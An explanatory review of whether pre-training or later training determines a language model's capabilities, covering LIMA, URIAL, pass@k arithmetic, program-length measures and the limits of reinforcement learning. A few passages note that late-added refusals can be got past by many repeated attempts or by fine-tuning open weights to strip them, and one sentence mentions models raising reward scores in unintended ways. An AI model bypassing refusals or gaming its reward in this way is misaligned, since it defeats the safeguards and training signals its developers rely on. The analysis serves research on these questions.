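# Whether Pre-training or Fine-tuning Determines a Language Model's Capabilities, and What Follows for Safety and Liability

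## How language models are trained, and what it means for a stage to "determine" a capability

A large language model is a computer program that calculates, for any run of text, how likely each possible next token is (a token is a word or a piece of one). Repeatedly picking a token and adding it to the text produces an answer, an essay or a piece of software.

Developers train a language model in stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. The later stages use far less data, with the narrower aim of making the model answer questions, follow instructions, reason at length and refuse some requests.

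Researchers disagree about what those later stages contribute. Some hold that nearly all of a model's knowledge and capability comes from pre-training and that later training mainly selects style and format, a view called the superficial alignment hypothesis. Others think later training, especially reinforcement learning, builds skills that the pre-trained model lacked. The disagreement is partly about evidence, but much of it is about what people mean by "capability" and "determine".

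### The stages in order

Pre-training produces the base model and needs no labeled data. The training algorithm compares the model's prediction of the next token in a stretch of text with the actual token, then adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that make it up) so that the actual token becomes slightly more likely. Lambert's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (2026) gives 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more as the usual amount of training text. Laboratories gather 10 to 20 times as much text as they end up using. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a run lasts weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips.

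A base model continues text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows this with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base and the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model correctly names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona, a deadline in a gambling law and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training the same Llama model further, also names Bush correctly, but gives only his dates in office before stopping.

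Mid-training comes between the two. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as the same next-word prediction on a smaller, better set of task-related data, done to make the model suitable for reinforcement learning. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists mathematics, coding, reasoning and the handling of long documents among the abilities that developers strengthen at this stage. The boundary with later training is blurry. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the fullest public record of a training run, describes a 100-billion-token mid-training mix that deliberately includes instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for later stages. A base model may therefore already have been trained on many exam questions, and an ability that a study credits to the base model may come from mid-training.

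Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token objective of pre-training but changes the data to prompts paired with good responses. OpenAI's 2022 model InstructGPT used about 10,000 such examples by Lambert's count, and Tülu 3 used about a million.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model writes its own answers and the training algorithm makes the better ones more likely. The two main kinds differ in how they judge answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people, or now often another AI model, compare two responses to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learns to predict which one wins. The language model is then trained to get high predicted scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as. Because the score only approximates what people want, developers have to watch for models that raise it in unintended ways. In reinforcement learning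 with verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer, for example by comparing the final number with the correct one or by running tests on code. This avoids relying on a predicted score, but the training algorithm has nothing to reinforce on problems the model never solves.

Ettinger and colleagues trained their 32-billion-parameter model in about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 chips. Pre-training, mid-training and a short extension to longer documents took about 47 of those days. Supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning took the other nine, much of which went to trying out settings. The team later ran the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 chips. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the base model scored 43.8% and the final reasoning model 96.2%. These scores are not directly comparable, because they come from separate test suites and the reasoning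 model writes out long working before it answers. The gain is still large for the smaller share of the computing, and it fits the wider trend, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use.

Different organizations can carry out different stages of training. Meta pre-trained Llama, and the Allen Institute trained it further to make Tülu. When a developer releases a model's parameters for download, anyone with enough chips can continue training it, whether to teach it radiology or to remove its refusals.

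### Knowledge, capability and propensity

Suppose someone gives a base model this line from a worksheet and samples 100 continuations: "A train covers 180 km in 2.5 hours. How far does it go in 4 hours at the same speed?" The answer is 288 km, and the model works it out correctly in five of them. In most of the others, it writes the next question on the worksheet, a teacher's note, or a forum reply. In a few, it tries the calculation and gets it wrong.

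In this example, the model's knowledge is the information its parameters hold about speed, distance and multiplication. Its capability is what it can do under some feasible way of asking or sampling. Its propensity is what it tends to do in ordinary use, which here is to write more worksheet text. Elicitation means getting a model to show a capability it already has. A tester could put two solved problems before the question, ask for the working step by step, draw many samples, or fine-tune the model briefly on the question-and-answer format. If one of these methods reliably produces the answer 288, it is very unlikely to have taught the model arithmetic.

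Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, argue roughly that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They identify the model with its parameters and architecture, and treat the prompt and the sampling method as background conditions. This is sensible, because a model shouldn't count as losing its ability to do arithmetic when a user changes a setting. But fine-tuning changes the parameters, so on a strict reading the fine-tuned model is a different model, and its success doesn't prove that the original had the capability. Most researchers do count light fine-tuning as a way of eliciting a capability the model already had. How light it must be is a matter of judgment, and some of the later disputes depend on it.

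Measuring propensities also differs from measuring capabilities, because a propensity can be too strong or too weak, while more capability does not make a system perform worse. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. An overly cautious system takes the $10 and an overly risk-seeking one gambles on the $500, so both miss the best option even if their arithmetic is perfect.

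What a model does by default can differ greatly from what it can do. In *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026), three commercial models gave 300 responses in total to ten scenarios and never resolved a story or problem through divine intervention, unexplained coincidence or the like. When explicitly asked to, each model did so in 24 to 26 of 30 attempts. The request was easy, and the experimenters added this check after registering their plan, but the results still suggest that a default rate of zero is very weak evidence about what a model can do.

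### How many attempts count

Testers put a number on this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

For the train problem, p is 0.05, meaning that one attempt succeeds 5% of the time. The chance that 64 attempts all fail is 0.95^64, or about 0.04, so pass@64 is about 96%. A tester who draws one answer will usually report that the model cannot do the problem, while a tester who draws 64 will usually report that the same model can.

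| Success per attempt (p) | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 64 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24% | 0.24% | 1.9% | 14% | 91% |
| 5% | 5% | 34% | 96% | almost 100% |
| 17% | 17% | 77% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

A benchmark score averages these curves over many problems, and two models' averages can cross as k increases. Suppose one model has p = 0.05 on each of two problems, and another always solves one and never solves the other. The first model's score rises from 5% at k = 1 to 96% at k = 64, while the second model's stays at 50%. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) use this effect to explain why reinforcement learning can raise pass@k for small k and lower it for large k. Training makes the model almost certain to solve some problems and less likely than before to solve others.

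Large k can also mislead, because a model can pass by guessing. On a four-option multiple-choice question, guessing succeeds with p = 0.25 per attempt, which gives a pass@16 of 99%. High pass@k is good evidence of capability only when a lucky answer is improbable or someone has read the model's working.

Wang and colleagues say training can create an ability as well as elicit one, and their case depends on where they draw the line. They treat a problem as out of reach when p, the model's chance of solving it in a single attempt, is below about 2.3%, which is roughly the highest rate still plausible after 128 straight failures. They treat it as within reach from 12.5%, where eight attempts yield one success on average. Suppose a problem has five independent steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. It then solves the whole problem with probability 0.3^5, or 0.24%. Training that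 raises each step to 70% raises the whole to 0.7^5, about 17%. This moves the problem from out of reach to within reach, even though the model could already do each step some of the time.

The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends heavily on where the line is drawn. Wang and colleagues write that a model with a 0.24% success rate shows no successes in 128 attempts, but their own formula gives it a 27% chance of at least one, and a 91% chance with 1,000 attempts. Someone who could make 1,000 attempts would say the ability was there all along and that training made it reliable. Neither description is wrong. The factual questions are how small p, the chance of success per attempt, was before training and whether the model could perform the separate steps. Sampling can only put an upper limit on p, not show that it is zero.

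### Three questions inside one

"Did pre-training determine this capability?" combines three questions. The origin question is where the information behind the capability came from. The counterfactual question is whether later training could have produced the capability from a weaker pre-trained model. The usability question is whether anyone could have used the capability without later training.

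The train problem illustrates all three. Suppose a company fine-tunes the base model with checkable rewards until it answers 288 on 95 attempts in 100. The information about speed and distance came from pre-training text, since a checker that returns only "right" or "wrong" supplies no facts about trains. (Had the company trained on a stronger model's written solutions instead, which is called distillation, some of the information would have come from that other model.) If the base model's p had been one in a million, 64 attempts on each of 1,000 such problems would have had about a 6% chance of producing even one correct answer to reward, so the same training would very probably have failed. Usability depends on the user. A tutoring app that shows a child one answer needs the later training, because a 5% success rate is too low to be useful. An engineer with an answer key and patience could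 have taken 64 samples from the base model and done nearly as well.

So pre-training determined the capability in the senses of origin and counterfactual, and later training determined it in the sense of usability for the app. People who disagree about what determines a capability are often answering different questions. For example, *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, presents the elicitation view that post-training extracts and amplifies valuable behaviors in the base model. It compares the base model to a Formula 1 chassis that the team improves all season with aerodynamic work. This is plausible as an account of origin, though the essay concedes that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new. For usability, the comparison suggests that post-training determines the capability, since the aerodynamic work is engineering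 that was not already in the chassis.

Experiments also show that the answer can depend on what "determine" means. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught small models two operations on five-digit strings: rotating the string by one place and adding three to its first digit. One model, Qwen3-1.7B, then performed each operation perfectly on its own but failed all 150 test problems that required chaining them, with 64 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning did not help. Qu then trained a copy of the model on 100 examples of chained operations. That copy succeeded on 6% of single attempts, and the same reinforcement learning raised this to 45%. The earlier supervised training taught the individual skills, but the model needed both the chained examples and reinforcement learning to combine them more than occasionally.

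The counterfactual answer also differed between models. Gemma-3-1B had the same preparation and the same score of zero on the test, but reinforcement learning raised its score to 48%. Its logs show that it improved because it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once before this training, which gave the algorithm successes to reward. Qu concludes that "does RL create new capabilities?" has no answer independent of the base model's state. That seems right for the counterfactual question, but the question of where a capability originated can still have a definite answer, at least when someone knows what the earlier training contained.

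Each question matters for safety or liability. Developers usually add refusals late in training. If late training changes a model's propensity to use a capability but leaves the capability intact, users may be able to recover it through repeated attempts or a little fine-tuning. If a model refuses a request 999 times in 1,000, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting past the refusal at least once. Courts and lawmakers have to decide when a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a developer itself. This is hard when the company adds no knowledge but raises the model's success rate at a task from 5% to 95%. If that ability then causes harm, the origin question points toward the firm that pre-trained the model and the usability question toward the firm that fine-tuned it.

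## How little it takes to adapt a base model

If a thousand examples, a short prompt or a few bytes of new parameters can turn a base model into a working assistant, the change cannot have added much knowledge, so most of what the assistant knows must already have been in the base model. Researchers have made this argument since 2023 with smaller and smaller changes. It is a good argument about where a capability came from, provided the change really is small and the test measures the ability people care about. Most disputes are about one of those two conditions.

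### A thousand examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. It holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities come "almost entirely" from pre-training, and that alignment (their word for the later stages) teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". They reasoned that, if this is right, a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a base model.

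To test this, the researchers fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMa on 1,000 prompts with responses, about 750,000 tokens, and used no reinforcement learning. They gathered 750 of the examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and took 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They wanted varied questions but answers in a consistent style, so they discarded Stack Exchange answers written in the first person and replaced wikiHow's opening "This article" with "The following answer".

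Crowd workers then compared the new model, LIMA, with other systems on 300 prompts. They preferred LIMA's answer or saw no clear difference in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model that had learned from human feedback. LIMA also did better than the same LLaMa model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. In further tests on a smaller model, more varied prompts and better answers raised the scores, while extra examples of the same kind had little effect.

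These results measure which answer people preferred, and people like fluent, well-organized answers. In a forum post called *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, an early critic objected that Zhou and colleagues reported no benchmark tests and never explained what it means to tune a model "sufficiently". The safety results show why that definition matters, because whether a thousand examples are sufficient depends on what rate of safe responses is acceptable. Thirteen of the 1,000 examples taught the model to refuse all or part of a harmful request. LIMA then responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

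### Three examples in a prompt

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared the chat version of Llama 2 with its base model token by token. They had the chat model answer 1,000 questions and checked, at each position, which token the base model would have written next given the same preceding text. The base model's first choice matched the chat model's token 77.7% of the time, and the chat model's token was among the base model's top three 92.2% of the time. Where the two disagreed, the chat model's token was usually a word like "However", "Here" or "cannot", used to organize an answer or decline to give one. The disagreements were concentrated near the start of the answer. They concluded that fine-tuning mainly teaches the style of an assistant.

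This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the base model was given the chat model's answer up to each token and so did not have to plan the answer itself. The tokens on which the two models differ can also matter a great deal. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues point out in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) that a weak chess engine may agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, and choosing the other 5% may still be very hard.

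*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) defines "superficial" knowledge as whatever a model can learn by changing only its last layer, which turns its internal state into a choice of token. Chen and colleagues trained only that layer of the Llama 2 base model to imitate the chat version. In one example, a customer buys pastries for $204, $160 and $330, which total $694. The adapted model set out the sum neatly, step by step, but gave the total as $894. The error was in a single token, the first digit, where the base model's most likely token was 8 and the chat model's was 6.

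In these tests, training the last layer recovered all of the chat model's improvement in avoiding unsafe and toxic answers, 78% of its improvement in truthfulness and 58% of its improvement in grade-school maths. By this definition, refusals seem to be mostly a matter of style, and arithmetic much less so. The definition is open to challenge, though, because knowledge a model already has need not be readable from its last layer.

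Lin and colleagues also tried adapting base models with no further training. Their method, URIAL, puts short instructions and three example answers before the user's question, 1,011 tokens in total. They tested it on their own set of 1,000 prompts, with GPT-4 grading most of the answers on a five-point scale. The base Mistral-7B with this prompt scored 4.63, and its fine-tuned version scored 4.44. The base Llama 2 70B also beat its chat version, 4.74 to 4.67, but the weaker Llama 2 7B scored below its chat version, 4.33 to 4.47. Lin and colleagues say that coding, maths and work as an agent may still need fine-tuning.

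The advantage did not hold up well on an established test. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, ran URIAL on MT-Bench, which scores two-turn conversations out of ten. In all nine pairs of base and fine-tuned models, the fine-tuned model had the higher average. The gap was smallest for Llama 2 70B and the first version of Mistral-7B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. The base version of GPT-4 with URIAL scored 6.50, and the released GPT-4 scored 8.99. Most of that difference came from the second turn, where the base model dropped to 5.04. Two-turn examples closed some of the gap for smaller models, so part of the problem was that URIAL's prompt never showed a follow-up question.

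Zhao and colleagues also found that much of URIAL's success came from its sampling settings, which always pick the most likely token and penalize repetition. With those settings and no examples, the Mistral-7B base model scored 6.61 on the first turn, against 7.00 with URIAL. This makes URIAL less impressive as a method but supports the broader claim, because a base model that follows instructions after a change of settings evidently already had the ability to do so.

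Hewitt and colleagues went further and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on only the answers in the LIMA data, without the questions. In head-to-head comparisons with a model trained on both, the answers-only model won 43% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality, and the base model won 2.4% of the time. Training on answers alone probably worked because the base model already matched questions to answers. It gave the right answer a higher probability than the answer to some other question 80% of the time, slightly more often than the fine-tuned model did, but both probabilities were too low for it to produce either answer.

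They then trained copies of the model on one narrow task each. A copy trained only on poems still used ordinary prose to answer a question about how US states got their names, and it won 23% of its comparisons. A copy trained on maths problems did about as well, but one trained on chess games produced chess games whatever the question. Finally, Hewitt and colleagues wrote three rules by hand instead of training the model further. The rules make stopping more likely as an answer gets longer, discourage repeated tokens, and raise or lower the probabilities of 15 particular words. The base model with these rules won 24% of its comparisons.

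A model that wins 24% of the time still loses about three times in four, so this is a low bar for following instructions. Instruction data in the pre-training set, which is now common, might explain the result. But Hewitt and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the main experiments on OLMo-7B, whose makers had not deliberately included any such data. A company that fine-tunes a base model for one narrow job may accidentally release a general assistant, so Hewitt and colleagues advise testing the model as one.

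### Where more examples keep helping

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, ran the kind of benchmark tests that LIMA lacked. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of maths, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps to answer. Accuracy P kept rising with the number of examples D, roughly as a power law,

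P ∝ D^(1/b),

where b is a constant fitted to each model and task. If b were 5, for example, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by 10^0.2, or about 1.6. A model at 20% would reach 32% with ten times the data and 50% with a hundred times. The law has to break down before 100%, but over the range they tested they found no early plateau of the kind the hypothesis predicts.

They also fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples each, one from the LIMA data and the other from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The LIMA copy got 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems right and the maths copy 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o judged the answers with the LIMA team's grading prompt, it preferred the LIMA copy 84.4% of the time and the maths copy 0.24% of the time. The judge did better on multi-step questions, where it favored the more accurate model by 57% to 20%. But the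 maths result is a serious problem for any study that relies on preferences alone, including LIMA.

The wrong answers showed a similar pattern when sorted by type. Formatting mistakes mostly disappeared within 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning mistakes kept falling up to the full training set of 7,500. Raghavendra and colleagues concluded that the hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification".

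They also tested the claim about knowledge, using 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's training data ended. One event was that Miley Cyrus had Spotify's most streamed song of 2023, and the harder question about it was who that artist's father is. After training on the events, the base model answered 37% of such questions correctly. A copy that had first practiced multi-step reasoning, on data with no new facts, answered 55%. When the event was given in the prompt instead, the base model scored 34% and the copy 71%. Later training can therefore add facts, although adding a hundred hardly contradicts a claim qualified by "almost entirely". The effect of the reasoning practice is more telling, because it roughly doubled the model's ability to use a fact given in the prompt.

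Determining whether such practice creates a skill or makes an existing one more reliable requires something like pass@k, not accuracy alone. The power law is also weaker evidence against the importance of pre-training than it first appears, because each further gain takes ten times as much data as the one before, and the models that started out better stayed better at every amount of data. In a later summary of more than 2,000 fine-tuning runs, Raghavendra wrote that a little supervised fine-tuning gives a base model the style of step-by-step reasoning, and that further examples help but bring small gains for the resources they require.

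Lambert reads the evidence in much the same way in his Interconnects essay on elicitation. He argues that LIMA got an important intuition right for the wrong reasons. A few thousand examples can change a model a lot and raise its score on chat-style tests, but such gains often don't carry over to harder abilities, which is why Meta would not train its chat models on LIMA's data alone. He still counts a maths dataset with up to 14.3 million examples as evidence for elicitation, because most of the improvement came early. But his "post-training" covers everything after the bulk of pre-training, including mid-training. That makes it easier to credit later stages with large gains, and harder to say that they added little information.

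*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extended the small-data argument from chat to difficult maths. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 817 worked solutions raised its score on the 2024 AIME, a hard American high-school competition, from 16.5% to 57.1%. (The paper also quotes a rise from 6.5%, but that is the same model's score after training on 100,000 less carefully chosen solutions.) An older Qwen model of the same size and design scored only 10.0% after fine-tuning on the same 817 solutions. It had seen less and poorer maths and code in pre-training, and Ye and colleagues conclude that a model must already have the knowledge before a few examples can bring it out. This comparison comes close to testing the counterfactual question, but it isn't a clean test because each model had also been through its maker's post-training.

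LIMO also involved more adaptation than one would expect from 817 examples. The starting model had already learned to follow instructions. Ye and colleagues chose the problems from a pool of tens of millions, and some of the solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason by reinforcement learning. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that good enough demonstrations can pass on behavior the model would never have produced on its own, while reinforcement learning that keeps a model close to its starting point may only amplify what it already does. We can't distinguish these cases by the number of examples.

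### Measuring the change in bits

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) describes using reinforcement learning to train just 13 parameters, 26 bytes in all, on top of a Qwen2.5 model with about 8 billion. The adapted model reached 91% on GSM8K. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well. Twenty-six bytes is about enough to store a phone number and a postcode, so the model's knowledge of arithmetic did not come from those parameters.

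Examples, parameters and prompts are hard to compare, and "knowledge", "capabilities" and "formats" had no exact definitions, so supporters and critics of the hypothesis could each read it in their own way. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) replaces all these measures and terms with one quantity, the length of a computer program.

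They define a task T as a set of possible inputs with their probabilities, plus a rule for scoring answers. The complexity of the task at a target score δ is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches that score:

C(T_δ) = the smallest length of P such that score(P) ≥ δ.

For grade-school maths at 90%, that program would presumably be enormous, because it has to understand English, plan the steps and do the sums. Now let the program use a model whose parameters are θ. The shortest program that reaches the same score with the model's help has length C(T_δ | θ), the conditional complexity. The information the model holds about the task is the difference:

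I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ).

Suppose the stand-alone program needed 10 gigabytes and the program that uses the model needed 100 kilobytes. The model would then hold almost 10 gigabytes of information about the task. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis says that a short program is enough to get a high score from a pre-trained model on many complex and useful tasks. Vergara-Browne and colleagues plot score against program length because any cut-off for "short" or "high" would be arbitrary.

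Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, but any working program gives an upper limit on it. The team wrote their programs in Python and did not count standard software libraries toward the length. They built the programs in three ways, which correspond to the three older arguments.

| Method | What the program contains | Where it did best |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Compressed training examples, which the program unpacks and uses to fine-tune the model | Medium lengths |
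| Parameters | A small set of extra trained weights, which the program adds to the model | Long programs |
| Inference control | A compressed prompt, which the program puts before each question | Short programs |

Data and prompts are compressed using the model itself. A token to which the model gives a probability of 1/2 takes one bit to encode, and a token at 1/1,024 takes ten. An example whose tokens all have high probability therefore adds almost nothing to the program's length, and most of the length comes from tokens the model gives low probability. This is a sensible way to count how much new information an example adds.

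The tests covered SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B on GSM8K (grade-school math problems), English-to-French translation, and IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys rules such as "do not use commas". On GSM8K the base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without an added program. A program of about 545 bytes, most of it the Python script, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. A program of about 151 kilobytes, the size of a photograph, raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs did little better. For translation, 499 bytes raised Olmo 3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. On IFEval all three models reached their best scores with a little over 1.25 megabytes. By comparison, the pre-training data for the two smaller models was 24 and 32 terabytes.

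### What pre-training makes possible and what post-training makes cheap

Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared three versions of the smaller models: one with random parameters, one after pre-training and one after post-training. With random parameters, no program they tried took Olmo 3 7B above 1.1% on GSM8K. After pre-training, the best program reached 67.6%, but it was about 5 million bits (625 kilobytes) long, and the best IFEval score required a program of about 3 megabytes. SmolLM3's maths score kept improving until programs reached around 6.2 gigabytes. After post-training, making programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made almost no difference, because the model was already close to its best.

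On this account, pre-training makes a high score reachable, and post-training shortens the program needed to reach it. That explains how LIMA and its critics could both report correct results. Zhou and colleagues studied how well a model can do with a very short program, and Raghavendra and colleagues studied how much a longer one adds. The account also fits the distinction between a capability's origin and its usability, since a capability that takes a megabyte of well-chosen data to bring out is of little use to someone typing a question.

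This account doesn't explain why post-training also raised the best score, from 58.4% to 82.8% for SmolLM3 on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. No program the team tried, of any length, got the pre-trained SmolLM3 to 82.8%. Some of the difference may come from GSM8K and IFEval training data, which the developers of both models had included in post-training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge this, and added translation and a fourth task, e-SNLI, to separate out the effect. Some of the difference may also come from mid-training. Their "pre-trained" checkpoint comes from the end of the first training stage, and SmolLM3 went through another 3.2 trillion tokens before post-training, which used only 37.5 billion. The measured gain from post-training therefore includes whatever those 3.2 trillion tokens added.

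The figure of 6.2 gigabytes is probably far too high as well. It is about the size of SmolLM3 at 16 bits per parameter, so the program in effect contained a complete fine-tuned copy of the model. But by the team's count, the compressed maths dataset used to produce such copies takes up about 30 million bits, or less than 4 megabytes. A program that contained the dataset and repeated the training should, in principle, produce the same copy. Because the upper limit can fall so easily by a factor of more than a thousand, it is a poor guide to how much information the task needs.

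Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that their limits may not be tight and that they cannot estimate C(T_δ), the length without any model. They therefore never measure I(T_δ; θ), the information a model holds about the task, although it is central to their definition. They suggest using it to judge whether releasing an open-weight model makes a dangerous task easier. Testers can at least put an upper limit on the conditional length, the number of bytes an attacker must add to the model. But a low limit would not show that the model made the task easier unless testers also knew how hard the task was without it.

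Program length also ignores how long the program runs and how much searching went into writing it. A short program containing only the rules of Go and a learning algorithm can come to play better than any person by playing against itself millions of times. Few people would call that skill superficial or say it was there at the start. Similarly, the problems and answer-checking program used for reinforcement learning on a language model might fit in a few megabytes, while the training runs for weeks and may leave the model able to do things it could not do before.

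This objection doesn't apply to Morris and colleagues' 26 bytes, because a model with those 13 parameters in place answers without further training. Their result is good evidence that, for that model and grade-school maths, reinforcement learning found a small adjustment that brought out an existing ability. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' experiments don't extend this finding to harder problems or longer runs. They use models that have already been through reinforcement learning, so they can't show whether it added an ability or only made an existing one easier to reach.

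## What theory says reinforcement learning can add

If a thousand examples or 13 parameters bring out an ability, the base model probably already had it. Reinforcement learning could still add abilities in other cases, and some researchers have tried to settle the question by proof. The simplest argument is that reinforcement learning cannot produce an answer to which the base model gives zero probability. This is true, but it doesn't limit ordinary language models, which give every answer some probability. They are limited by how long training has to search before it finds something to reward.

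### The argument from zero probability

Many reinforcement learning methods penalize a model for moving away from its starting point. Write π0(y|x) for the probability that the base model gives answer y to question x, π(y|x) for the same probability after training, and r(x,y) for the reward. Training then tries to maximize

E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π‖π0),

where E is the average over the trained model's answers. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far those answers have moved from the base model's, and β is the strength of the penalty. If training could reach any distribution over answers at all, the best one would be

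π*(y|x) = π0(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The proof is short. For each question, the objective equals β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π‖π*). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best π is π*.

In this formula, reinforcement learning only reweights the base model's answers. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, setting β = 0.2 multiplies the weight of every correct answer by e^5, or about 148. Accuracy on a question that the base model gets right 5% of the time, like the train problem, rises to 89%. Accuracy on a question that it gets right once in a million attempts rises to only about 0.015%. With a weaker penalty, β = 0.05, the factor is about 485 million, and accuracy on the one-in-a-million question rises to 99.8%. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*,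 point out that every correct answer to a question gets the same factor. A method that accounted for a tenth of the base model's correct answers still accounts for a tenth afterwards.

*The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (Lv, Sun and colleagues, 2025) concludes that reinforcement learning from human feedback amplifies a model's abilities but does not create them. Lv and colleagues define a model as having the capacity to answer a question if it gives the correct answer any probability above zero. In their account, the training pulls a model toward an improved version of the base model and away from a degraded one. The improved version is a reweighting of the base model, and no factor can raise a probability of exactly zero. If the base model gives a correct line of reasoning zero probability, the improved version does too, even with a good reward model. Lv and colleagues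 say this explains why base models often catch up with their trained versions when both get many attempts.

### Why the limit is one of cost

A language model assigns probabilities to tokens with a softmax, which raises e to the power of each token's score and divides by the total. Since e to any finite power is positive, every token has a positive probability at every position. Wu and colleagues note that every finite answer therefore has a positive probability too, unless the sampling settings exclude unlikely tokens. The zero probability in the argument therefore hardly ever occurs.

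Lv and colleagues' definition of capacity has the same problem, because practically every model meets it. A model with random parameters that treats 100,000 possible tokens as equally likely gives any particular 100-token proof a probability of 10^−500. That is not zero, so by their definition the model has the capacity to write the proof, even though nobody could sample it in practice.

The formula also describes an ideal end point that real training may not reach. It gives each question its own best distribution, and success on one question has no effect on any other. Real training adjusts one set of parameters shared by all questions, which can help or hurt. An update that makes a correct step more likely on one problem often makes similar steps more likely on others, which is presumably how a few early successes taught the Gemma model in Qu's experiment to solve new problems. Wu and colleagues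 prove that the ideal reweighting never lowers expected pass@k, but they find that after real training runs, models fail some problems that the base model could solve.

Only the part of the argument about the amount of sampling required still holds. Training can reinforce an answer only after sampling it, and the base model largely determines how many samples that takes.

### The price of a first reward

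Suppose a solution has h steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and a checker looks only at the final answer. If errors are independent, an attempt succeeds with probability p^h, and the first success takes 1/p^h attempts on average.

| Chance of getting each step right | Success rate, ten steps | Attempts per success, ten steps | Attempts per success, twenty steps |
|---|---|---|---|
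| 90% | 35% | 3 | 8 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 35 | 1,250 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 1,024 | 1 million |
| 30% | 0.0006% | 170,000 | 29 billion |

If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, reinforcement learning has plenty of correct solutions to reward. At 30%, a ten-step solution succeeds about 6 times in a million, so the model needs roughly 170,000 attempts to earn one reward. A small improvement in the base model, from 30% to 40% per step, cuts that to about 9,500.

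Errors are often not independent. Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) chained grade-school maths questions in *h1* so that each answer fed into the next question. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved 82.8% of single questions. With independent errors it would have solved 68.5% of chains of two, but it solved 35.1%. Training on single questions raised its score on them to 86.8%, but raised its score on chains of two only to 37.1%. Motwani and colleagues infer that carrying results from one step to the next is a separate skill, so p^h can overestimate success on chains. It can also underestimate success, since a model may notice and correct its mistakes, and many problems have more than one correct solution.

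Rare rewards also make each update less useful. In a simplified mathematical model, Motwani and colleagues show that an update's signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to the number of attempts in the batch times the success rate. When only the final answer earns a reward, the batch has to grow exponentially with the length of the solution to keep this ratio from falling.

### Lowering the price

A curriculum starts with short problems and moves to longer ones as the model masters each length. Suppose the model already gets nine steps in a row right half the time, and gets the tenth right 30% of the time. A ten-step attempt then succeeds 15% of the time, so a reward comes about every seven attempts instead of every 170,000. In Motwani and colleagues' analysis, a curriculum needs batches that grow only in proportion to the length of the solution, provided the model doesn't forget earlier steps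 while it learns later ones.

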